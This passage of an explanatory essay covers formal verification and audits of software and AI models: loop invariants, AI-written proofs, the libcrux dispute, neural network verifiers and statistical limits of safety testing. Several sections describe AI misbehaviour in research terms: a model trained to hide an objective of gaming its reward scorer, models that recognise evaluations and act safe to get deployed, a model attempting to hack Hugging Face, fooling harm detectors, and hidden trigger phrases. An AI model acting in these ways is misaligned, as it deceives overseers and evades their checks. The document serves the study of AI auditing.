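4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

If someone changes the program in transit, the statement in step 3 may change too, and the checker rejects the proof if it no longer proves that statement. If it still does, the changed program also obeys the policy. Step 3 also prevents the error that Sundance made, where a solver supplied a valid proof of a different problem.

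For programs with loops, the proof usually depends on a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the start of the loop. In this example, the array a has n elements, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
i = 0
while i != n:
    read a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy requires i to be between 0 and n − 1 whenever the program reads a[i]. A suitable invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and it has to pass the same three checks as the invariant x ≤ 5 in the Horn-clause example:

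1. **It holds at the start.** At that point i is 0, and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n is true as long as n is not negative.
2. **Each round preserves it.** If 0 ≤ i ≤ n and the loop continues, i is not n, so it is at most n − 1. After the program adds 1, i is still at most n.
3. **It makes the read safe.** If 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i is not n, then i is between 0 and n − 1.

Together the checks cover arrays of every length. The first check fails if n can be negative, so the report has to specify who guarantees that it can't be. Finding the invariant is the hard part. The statement i ≥ 0 is also true and passes the first two checks, but it fails the third because it allows i to be larger than n.

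Suppose the last line added 2 instead of 1. With an array of six elements, i would go through 0, 2 and 4 and stop at 6, so any test on an array of even length would pass. With five elements, i would jump from 4 to 6, miss the stopping point and read outside the array. The second check fails because i = 4 and n = 5 satisfy the invariant before the step but not after it.

Software verifiers search for such invariants automatically, and they compete every year in SV-COMP, the competition from which Sultan and colleagues took their programs. In 2015 the researchers behind SV-COMP published a common format in which a verifier describes a path to the error, so that a different tool can follow the path and confirm the bug. A format for correctness followed in 2016, in which a verifier lists invariants for places in the program. A second tool then has to confirm that the invariants hold and that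 they rule out the error, which can be nearly as hard as verifying the program again. If the list is empty or unhelpful, a strong second tool may still find a proof on its own, in which case its approval does little to show that the first tool's evidence was good.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Writing such proofs for real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The system turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input could make the program fail.

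EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Within these limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is a narrower claim than "123 secure libraries". Most people run the libraries on other processors, where a different compiler produces machine code that the proofs don't cover. The proofs also don't cover the logic bugs that the agents in Dedaub's test tended to miss, because a program can show one customer another customer's records and still exit normally.

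Even so, the proofs went well beyond fuzzing. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. The proof assistant Rocq can check them, though they are too long for anyone to read.

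Like cake_lpr's correctness proof, these proofs cover machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives the same reason for working on machine code in a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the type used in most PCs and servers. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

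The compression library lean-zip shows how flaws can remain in code that a proof doesn't cover. Claude Code wrote much of the library in about two months under the direction of Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory vulnerabilities in the library, but did find a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs, and a way to make the library's unverified archive code stop responding. The theorem covers neither the runtime nor the archive code. It also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it.

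### The Miden audit

Proofs of this kind are beginning to appear in commercial audits. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) attributes the trend to AI tools that can do more of the work. The most detailed example is an audit of the Miden VM by Trail of Bits, the firm that examined Serai. Dahlgren's *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (2026) describes how the firm spent six months preparing for it.

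The Miden VM is a virtual machine that runs a program and produces a proof that the run was correct, so that others don't have to rerun the program. Part of the audit covered its core library, a set of cryptographic procedures written in the VM's own assembly language. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there, so the code never names the values it works on, which makes it hard to read. Almost no tools for the language existed.

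The auditors had AI agents build the tools from scratch. One tool annotated the code in the auditors' editor with what each instruction does to the stack. Another decompiled procedures into readable pseudocode, and a third searched for suspicious patterns. The agents also wrote a model of the machine in Lean.

The decompiler took the most work, with more than 100 AI-written changes over several months. Claude planned and wrote the code, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. After each new feature, agents decompiled randomly selected procedures and compared the output with the original code. Any error they found became a permanent test. Some procedures don't declare how many inputs they take, and different branches can leave different numbers of values on the stack. A misleading translation could have led a reviewer to approve faulty code, so the auditors restricted the decompiler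 to a part of the language it could translate correctly.

The tools found real vulnerabilities. In the one Dahlgren describes, the library accepted a value from the prover (the party that runs the program and produces the proof) without validating it. Programs for such machines often take values from the prover because checking an answer can take less work than computing it. To divide 391 by 17, for example, a program can accept 23 from the prover and confirm that 17 × 23 = 391. Because the library lacked such a check, a dishonest prover could have forged signatures and stolen funds from account holders. An LRAT checker, by contrast, verifies every hint before relying on it.

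The Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, covering a large component of the core library. But the proofs depend on the Lean model, in which an instruction may behave differently than it does on the real machine.

This preparation makes an audit more useful when it finds no vulnerabilities. If the auditors had found none, the client would still have had 95 theorems that anyone could recheck and published tools to run again after each change. An ordinary report with no findings gives the client little beyond the auditors' word that they looked. For code that the proofs don't cover, the client would still depend on how good the auditors' search was.

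### The dispute over Cryspen's verified library

Readers can also assume that "formally verified" covers more than it does. In February 2026 a dispute broke out over libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen advertises as formally verified. The critic, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits, and much of the public account of the dispute comes from its posts.

The first complaints concerned code that nobody had verified. In November 2025, libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on different computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces this to fallback code that passed wrong arguments and corrupted the results on processors without certain instructions. The post lists further flaws in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. In one, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages,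 so the encryption reused a number that must never repeat. This could let an attacker recover messages.

Cryspen replied on 12 February in a post titled "The strengths and limits of formal verification". As its critics quote it, the company wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that it would be very interested to hear of any. It said the November fault was in a fallback implementation and another was in an unverified wrapper. Symbolic Software complains that the reply left out four of six flaws, and that Cryspen closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes as not made in good faith, then adopted them.

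The critics then looked at the verified part. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports three errors there, all concerning ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Two were in the specification that the code is supposed to match.

One of these was a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers into d bits and later expands a compressed value y by computing 3,329 × y / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Rounding with whole-number division requires adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. The specification always added 1,664 instead, which is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, the value 0 should expand to 0, but the specification gives 832. The critics overstate this error a little when they write that the specification is wrong for every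 input at all five values of d they list. For d = 11, it is right for more than two-thirds of inputs, including 0.

The specification of encryption also left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. Both errors were in the specification, and the program was correct. A complete proof that the program matched the specification would have been impossible, and attempting one would have exposed the errors. But Cryspen's build system had "admitted" the proof connecting the two, meaning it accepted the proof without checking it.

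The remaining error was a false lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit. Any real check would have rejected it, but the build system skipped slow proofs by default, and the critics found no automated run that included them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the file as fully verified.

| Where the error was | Example | Was the running code wrong? |
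|---|---|---|
| Unverified code | Fallback for some processors, message counter | Yes |
| Specification | Rounding, missing conversion | No |
| Unchecked proof | 12-bit numbers that "fit in one bit" | No |

Cryspen's statement is thus true in a narrow sense, because none of the three later errors made the program compute a wrong result. But the documentation described these parts as proven correct when no such proof existed. Users had only the usual evidence from tests and careful programming that the code was right. A build that fails on any unlisted assumption, like the one in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, would have prevented this.

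Similar confusion can follow any announcement of verified software. In 2025 the developers of SP1 Hypercube, a system that does much the same job as the Miden VM, announced a project to verify all of its core components for one processor design. After a bug was found in the system, Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, had to explain that the verification had established strong properties for only certain parts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells such verification, but the Cryspen case supports their argument.

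### Measuring how much a search misses

Much software has no specification precise enough for a proof, so an audit can only search for bugs. One can still measure how good the search is by planting bugs. If someone hides 20 bugs in a copy of the code and the auditor finds 16, the detection rate for bugs of that kind is 80%. If the auditor also found eight real bugs of the same kind, there were probably about ten, so about two remain.

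If the auditor found no real bugs, the owner's confidence in that result should depend on the auditor's detection rate. Suppose the owner had thought there was a 30% chance that the code contained one real bug. After a clean search with a detection rate of 80%, the chance falls to about 8%. With a rate of 45%, which the median agent achieved on Dedaub's Solidity audits, it falls only to 19%.

The planted bugs have to resemble the real ones. An auditor may find 80% of missing bounds checks and hardly any accounting errors. A sample of 20 is also small, and finding 16 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Old bugs from real projects are more realistic than invented ones, but a model may have seen them in training. An untrusted AI that can tell which bugs are planted could also report those and keep quiet about others.

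Another method, called capture-recapture, needs no planted bugs. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose two reviewers examine the same code independently. One finds 12 bugs and the other finds 10, and six of the bugs are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of one half. If the ten bugs on the second list are half of all the bugs, there are 20:

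12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different bugs, so an estimated four remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that a bug on one list is no more likely than any other bug to be on the second list. Similar AI reviewers violate that assumption. Suppose a program has ten obvious bugs, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, each of which either has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 9 + 2 = 11 bugs, and about 8.3 are on both lists. The formula then gives 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15 bugs in total, when there are 30. The reviewers have found about 14 between them, so the formula implies that about one bug is left, when about 16 are. In the extreme case, two copies of one model produce identical lists, and the formula estimates that no bugs remain.

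Mansouri's figures make it possible to try the method on real audits, treating the human auditors as one reviewer and all the agents as the other. The auditors found 61 serious bugs and the agents found 48, of which 32 were also in the human reports. The formula gives an estimated total of 61 × 48 / 32, or about 92. Since 77 different bugs are known, about 15 would remain unseen. Applying the formula to each severity level separately gives 8 critical, about 17 high and about 75 medium bugs, for a total of 100, with 23 unseen. This estimate is higher because medium bugs were harder for both people and agents to find, which the combined calculation ignores. Some medium bugs are presumably harder to find than others, so even 23 may be too low.

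Using different models helps only if they miss different bugs, which is hard to know beforehand. zkSecurity found that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered most of the bugs in CIRCL, while GPT-5.3 mainly confirmed them. A few weeks later, the next versions of the two models had nearly swapped roles.

Capture-recapture also can't support a report of no bugs, because the formula divides zero by zero when both reviewers find nothing. It helps estimate how many bugs remain after the auditors have found some, whereas planted bugs can be used even when the auditors find no real ones.

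### What a checkable clean report could contain

A report of no vulnerabilities would be much easier to check if it came with the following items, some of which auditors already provide:

| Item | What the reader can check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the code | Whether the report is about the program in use | Common practice |
| Properties claimed | What "no vulnerabilities" covers, and under which assumptions | Practice in verification projects |
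| Proofs | Whether a trusted checker accepts them | Practice in some projects, such as Miden |
| Tests that the reader can rerun | Whether the results are real | Common for reported bugs, a proposal for clean results |
| Parts not examined | Where a flaw could remain | Audits usually state their scope, but full lists of assumptions are rare |
| Measured detection rates | How often the same search finds a bug that is there | Proposal |

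The version matters because even a small later change can introduce a flaw. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, lets the reader confirm that the installed code is the code that was audited. The list of properties should be as specific as the one for the 123 libraries, which states the entry points, size limit and processor model. Proofs should come with the command that checks them in full, so that nobody mistakes a skipped proof for a checked one.

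An audit's list of the parts it did not examine can matter more than its findings. zkSecurity describes two systems that attackers could exploit because the initial setup of their cryptographic proofs was not completed properly. Benevolent hackers used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million from one system, and an attacker drained the other. Most audits exclude this setup, although an AI can detect the mistake with a very simple prompt. A reader who saw "setup not examined" in a clean report would have known to have it checked.

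Dedaub has shown that a detection rate can be measured, but it did so in a separate experiment on old audits. The rate given in a report of no vulnerabilities should come from the same agent, run with the same prompt and budget on the same kind of code. Someone other than the auditor should choose the test bugs and keep them secret until the search is over. Repeating the search costs only $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines with a single prompt to a flagship model. Dedaub's best pipeline cost about $756 for the same amount of code, and people still have to create realistic bugs and judge which findings match them.

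## Tests of AI models that find no dangerous behaviour

An auditor can read a program's code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training, which mean little to a reader. People who want to know whether a model ever does something dangerous therefore mostly run it and watch what it does. But it is possible to prove precisely stated claims about small networks.

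### Checking every input within a given distance

An image classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. Pixel changes too small for people to notice can make it pick a different label. A neural network verifier tries to rule this out for a particular image. The user specifies a distance, such as 2/255 of full brightness for each pixel, and the verifier searches for an image within that distance that gets a different label. If none exists, the network is robust for that image. This negative answer covers far more images than anyone could test.

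Many such networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, explain verification with a tiny network that has two inputs and two ReLUs:

```
a = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y = ReLU(-2a)
```

Suppose x1 is between 2 and 3, and x2 is between −1 and 1. Can y be between 0.25 and 0.5? If the network contained only weighted sums, a verifier could answer with linear inequalities, as SMT solvers do. A ReLU is not linear, but it has two linear phases. When it is active, its output equals its input, and when it is inactive, its output is 0. The verifier therefore splits the question into cases:

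| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Why the case is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Either | x1 − x2 would have to be at most 0, but it is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Active | Inactive | y would be 0, which is below 0.25 |
| Active | Active | −2a would have to be at least 0, but a is at least 1, so −2a is at most −2 |

Every case fails, so no input in the range produces such an output.

A network with n ReLUs can have 2^n cases. Verifiers avoid many of them by first working out the range of each intermediate value. In this example, x1 − x2 is always at least 1, so the first ReLU is always active and needs no split. But the general problem is NP-complete, and Isac and colleagues note that short proofs for all negative answers would imply NP = coNP.

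### Networks that were robust only in exact arithmetic

Verifiers usually model the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so adding 1 twice leaves the number unchanged. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding the resulting 2 gives 16,777,218. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and software libraries.

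*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding errors can make the verifier MIPVerify wrong when it declares a network robust. Jia and Rinard took an image for which MIPVerify had declared the network robust and darkened it until the verdict was about to change. They then had the verifier find a nearby image that the network only just labelled correctly. They made random changes of less than a millionth to that image's pixels, keeping those that helped, until rounding errors made the network change its label. The mislabelled image was within the permitted distance, where MIPVerify had found that no such image existed. Jia and Rinard searched separately for each of five ways of computing the network's layers, because each rounds differently.

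These images lie at the very edge of what the verifier had approved, so the error might be considered harmless, but it is more serious if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard showed that someone who chooses a network's structure and weights can make another verifier, CROWN, give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues also built a network that causes errors in a complete verifier, one that is meant to settle every question it finishes. Anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network has to expect such attempts.

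### Certificates from Marabou

Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to write a proof whenever it finds no counterexample. The proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a ReLU into its two phases. Each branch ends in a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, as in SMT proofs about linear arithmetic. A checker confirms that every split covers both phases and that the multipliers produce the contradictions.

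One test of proof checking used neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Marabou reported no counterexample for 113 questions, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million final branches in total. The checker rejected 77 of these branches, probably because of rounding errors in the multipliers. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed that each rejected branch was impossible, taking less than 20 seconds per branch. All 113 verdicts were therefore right, although 16 of the proofs contained errors.

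Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. This understates the slowdown, because the researchers had switched off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs of their deductions. The proofs also did not cover mistakes Marabou might make when it first simplified the question.

A certificate of this kind exposes rounding errors in the verifier, but it describes the network as a function on real numbers, and the network that people run also rounds. An image like those of Jia and Rinard could therefore exist even when the certificate is valid.

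Later work followed much the same course as in SAT solving. Marabou's own proof checker was an ordinary program that users had to trust, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a formally verified one. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production worked with only some of the verifier's features. Proof size is another obstacle. A proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that its best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average. It also reports that only a handful of attempts had been made to get proofs from verifiers.

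### A competition without proofs

In the 2026 round of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a verifier that reported that a property holds still did not have to prove it. Its answer stood unless another competitor found a valid counterexample. The organisers did check reported violations, by running the input that the verifier had to supply through the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call compulsory proofs a longer-term goal.

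A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. At these rates, guessing that a property holds pays off on average if the guess is more than 94% likely to be right, even when other competitors expose every error. These are some of the results from the main track, which had 3,373 questions:

| Verifier | Place | "Holds" | "Violated" | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
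| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The last column includes reported violations without a valid counterexample, so it does not show how often a verifier wrongly answered "holds".

SobolBox gave its 204 "holds" answers without proof. It tries many inputs, looks for the highest and lowest outputs it can find, and answers "holds" if these stay within the permitted range. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted them the same way as results from verifiers that reason about every input.

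Vibecheck gives a different reason to want proofs. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly running Opus 4.8, and it came close to beating the leading verifier. Nobody found an error in its answers. But as with AI-written SAT solvers, agreement with other programs is the weakest evidence on questions that only the new program can answer.

The organisers include questions that can expose false "holds" answers. One set contains networks translated from random SAT formulas with known answers. Each network can produce a certain output exactly when its formula is satisfiable. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding.

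The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training), and most were far smaller. Even for small networks, verifiers leave many questions unanswered. One network labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was both correct and robust for 66.0% of all the test images. The verifier reached no verdict on another 6.6% within 1,000 seconds.

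### Why these proofs do not reach language models

The largest language models are hard to verify partly because they have trillions of parameters. Another difficulty is that a developer who wants to show that a model can't help with an attack can't give the verifier a simple range of inputs to check, because users can write almost any kind of prompt, hold long conversations and attach files. A harmless request may also differ from a dangerous one by a single word.

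A benchmark called safeNLP shows how far the competition has got with language. One of its networks has to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's creators reword the sentence and draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all the versions. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. A rewording that the creators didn't think of may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

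"Helps with an attack" also has no formal definition. A verifier can check whether one output is larger than another, but whether an answer helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows and does next. One could define the property with a program that labels each answer as catastrophic or harmless. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers such a detector, built from AI models, and warns that a smarter model might learn to fool it. In that case, a correct proof that no answer triggers the detector would not show that no answer helps with an attack.

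Testers therefore have to search for dangerous behaviour, and what they find depends on how hard they try. A model that fails a task after one plain request may succeed with better instructions, more attempts or access to tools. It may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the Alignment Research Center's executive director, says that AI systems are already fully aware of being evaluated. It argues that a model that simply wanted developers to deploy it widely would do whatever made it look safe in every test.

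### How much a clean run of tests can rule out

Suppose a model shows a certain behaviour with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing nothing in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. The last column below shows how many events a rate equal to the bound would produce in a million uses:

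| Trials without an event | Upper bound on the rate | Events per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model can pass three hundred trials without a failure and still fail thousands of times in a widely used product. Its true failure rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

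Even these bounds are often too optimistic, because the trials are not independent. Suppose a tester uses 30 prompts and runs each ten times. The 300 trials suggest a bound of 1%, but they cover only 30 different prompts. If the model always fails on 2% of possible prompts and never on the rest, a sample of 30 will include none of the bad prompts 55% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the tester's. A model might fail only when a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. If the phrase appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts, even millions of random tests will probably miss it, and the bound for ordinary prompts will be correct. Someone who knows the phrase can still make the model fail every time. Malicious users look for such inputs and share them, so the failure rate they experience may be unrelated to the rate in the tests. They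 can also repeat a prompt that rarely works. If it works once in 10,000 attempts, a user who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A verifier avoids this problem because its proof covers the worst input in the box, however unlikely anyone is to choose it.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

Testers can learn about a rare behaviour before it appears. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and testers can use these probabilities to compute how likely it is to give a particular answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to forecast how the model will respond to many more prompts.

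Suppose the highest probability of a dangerous response to any one prompt is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. Ordinary testing on these prompts would probably produce no dangerous responses. But if the pattern continues, a million prompts will include one to which the model responds dangerously about once in 100 attempts.

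The forecast depends on the pattern continuing and the later prompts coming from the same source as the earlier ones. If a model reacts only to one odd phrase, every ordinary prompt might have an elicitation probability close to zero, with no trend to extrapolate. The method may therefore warn of behaviour that becomes gradually more likely across prompts, but it can't rule out an isolated trigger.

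Another approach uses the model's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center illustrates the potential gain with an example. Suppose an answer is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Observing one directly would take about 10^18 samples, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

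The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Someone has to show from the model's structure that this doesn't happen, because assuming it is risky with a model trained to pass tests.

These methods are far from this goal in practice. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former members of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling. The team has since turned to much simpler networks with random weights. ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of such networks more efficiently than sampling. Trained models are harder because the algorithm would need to account for the structure they gained in training.

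### Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm

Developers who want to release a model have to turn test results into a claim about safety. They can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965.

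An inability argument is a safety case with a negative claim at its centre. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts it, the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out how to construct such an argument about cyberattacks:

1. Identify risk models, which are ways in which the AI could lead to harm. For example, an amateur might use it to break into a company's network.
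2. Derive proxy tasks from them, such as breaking into a practice network.
3. Decide how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets and how many attempts.
4. Connect the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable.

A conclusion that a model isn't dangerous could be wrong for several reasons. The list of risk models may leave out the attack that someone eventually carries out. A proxy task may be harder than the real attack, in which case failing it doesn't show that the model can't carry out the attack. The testers may also have failed to get the model's best performance, which a determined user might get by putting in more effort.

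None of these conditions has a checker. If the developer publishes enough to repeat the tests, a reader can confirm that the model failed them, but the reader still has to judge whether the tests support the conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches an inability argument for a current system but explicitly does not claim that the argument would be sufficient or sound.

An inability argument also goes out of date quickly, because a new tool or a better way of prompting can make an old result obsolete even if the language model has not changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of its development until its retirement. The claim that the strongest models are unable to carry out cyberattacks may no longer be plausible. *Returning to ARC* cites a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,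 as an example of existing behaviour. The developer of such a model would have to argue from its safeguards or its motives instead, and both are harder to test than whether it fails at a task.

### Audits of models with a planted flaw

One can measure how well an audit finds flaws in a model by planting one, as is done with bugs in software. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth was the only team that could not examine the model's weights or training data.

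Four attempts, three of them successful, are too few to give a useful detection rate. The result is consistent with any rate between about 19% and 99%, and the teams did not have equal access. But the experiment suggests giving less weight to a clean report from auditors who could only talk to the model.

Later that year, Anthropic had AI agents attempt the same audit, which could then be repeated many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. If we start from a 30% chance of a flaw, as in the software audit, one run in which a single agent finds nothing lowers that chance only to 27%. If the combined runs find nothing, it falls to 20%.

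As with software, these rates apply only to flaws like the planted one. A flaw designed to avoid detection may leave far fewer traces. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted flaws are provably undetectable by any efficient test.

Access to the weights does not necessarily help against a determined opponent. The Alignment Research Center notes that most cryptographers believe any algorithm, including one inside a neural network, can be obfuscated so that the finished code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. The centre therefore wants to watch a model during training and record structure as it forms, before it can be hidden. This might help a developer who trains the model, but not a customer who receives only the finished model.

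### Whether every surprising "never" has an explanation

If a model never behaves dangerously, perhaps something in its structure explains why. Such an explanation might serve as a certificate even where a full proof is infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this idea as a mathematical conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

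The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never give two inputs the same output. The relevant property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For a typical circuit, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of strings, each of those inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of finding none would be roughly 10^−445.

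Some circuits do have the property, and for a simple reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and pointing this out settles the matter without any search. The conjecture is that there is always something to point out. More precisely, it says that a fast checker exists with two features:

- For every circuit that has the property, some short explanation makes the checker accept.
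- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

The centre first considered a different property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a checker could test that on a few random inputs without an explanation, so the conjecture would have been true for an uninteresting reason.

The checker must be complete but need not be sound. If it also had to be sound, rejecting every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The weaker requirement is more plausible, but it makes acceptance much less informative. The property holds for far fewer than 1% of random circuits, so a checker that accepts 1% of them would nearly always be wrong when it accepts one. An untrusted designer could also search for a circuit that the checker wrongly accepts, rather than choosing one at random.

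If the conjecture is true, such behaviour always leaves a trace that a computer can recognise. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that this would be evidence that rare behaviours create detectable structure, which would make it feasible to understand models from the inside. If the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models too.

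They also took a step towards a version for neural networks. Using an approximation for wide networks, they proved that a deep network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The ordinary ReLU fails this condition, but subtracting a suitable constant from it fixes this. For networks that meet the condition, they propose a similar coincidence to explain, which is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative.

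The conjecture appears to still be open. A 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself under a plausible extra assumption, but this doesn't tell us whether either version is true. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The Center acknowledges in its research overview that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

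Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, and someone would still have to find it. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but gives less than even odds that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it. The director also gives about a 10% chance that the centre achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

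## Interactive proofs and debate: questioning the prover when no short proof exists

The time needed to read a proof from beginning to end grows with its length, and some proofs of unsatisfiability fill hundreds of terabytes. Checking takes far less time if the checker can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover claims that a formula is unsatisfiable, and a program called the verifier asks it questions, choosing some of them at random. The prover can answer them all if the claim is true, but if it is false, the verifier will almost certainly detect that, however much computing power the prover has.

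### Checking a sum one variable at a time

The sum-check protocol starts by turning the formula into a polynomial. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, replaces "not x" with 1 − x, "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. Zero stands for false and any positive number for true. The unsatisfiable formula with the clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y) becomes

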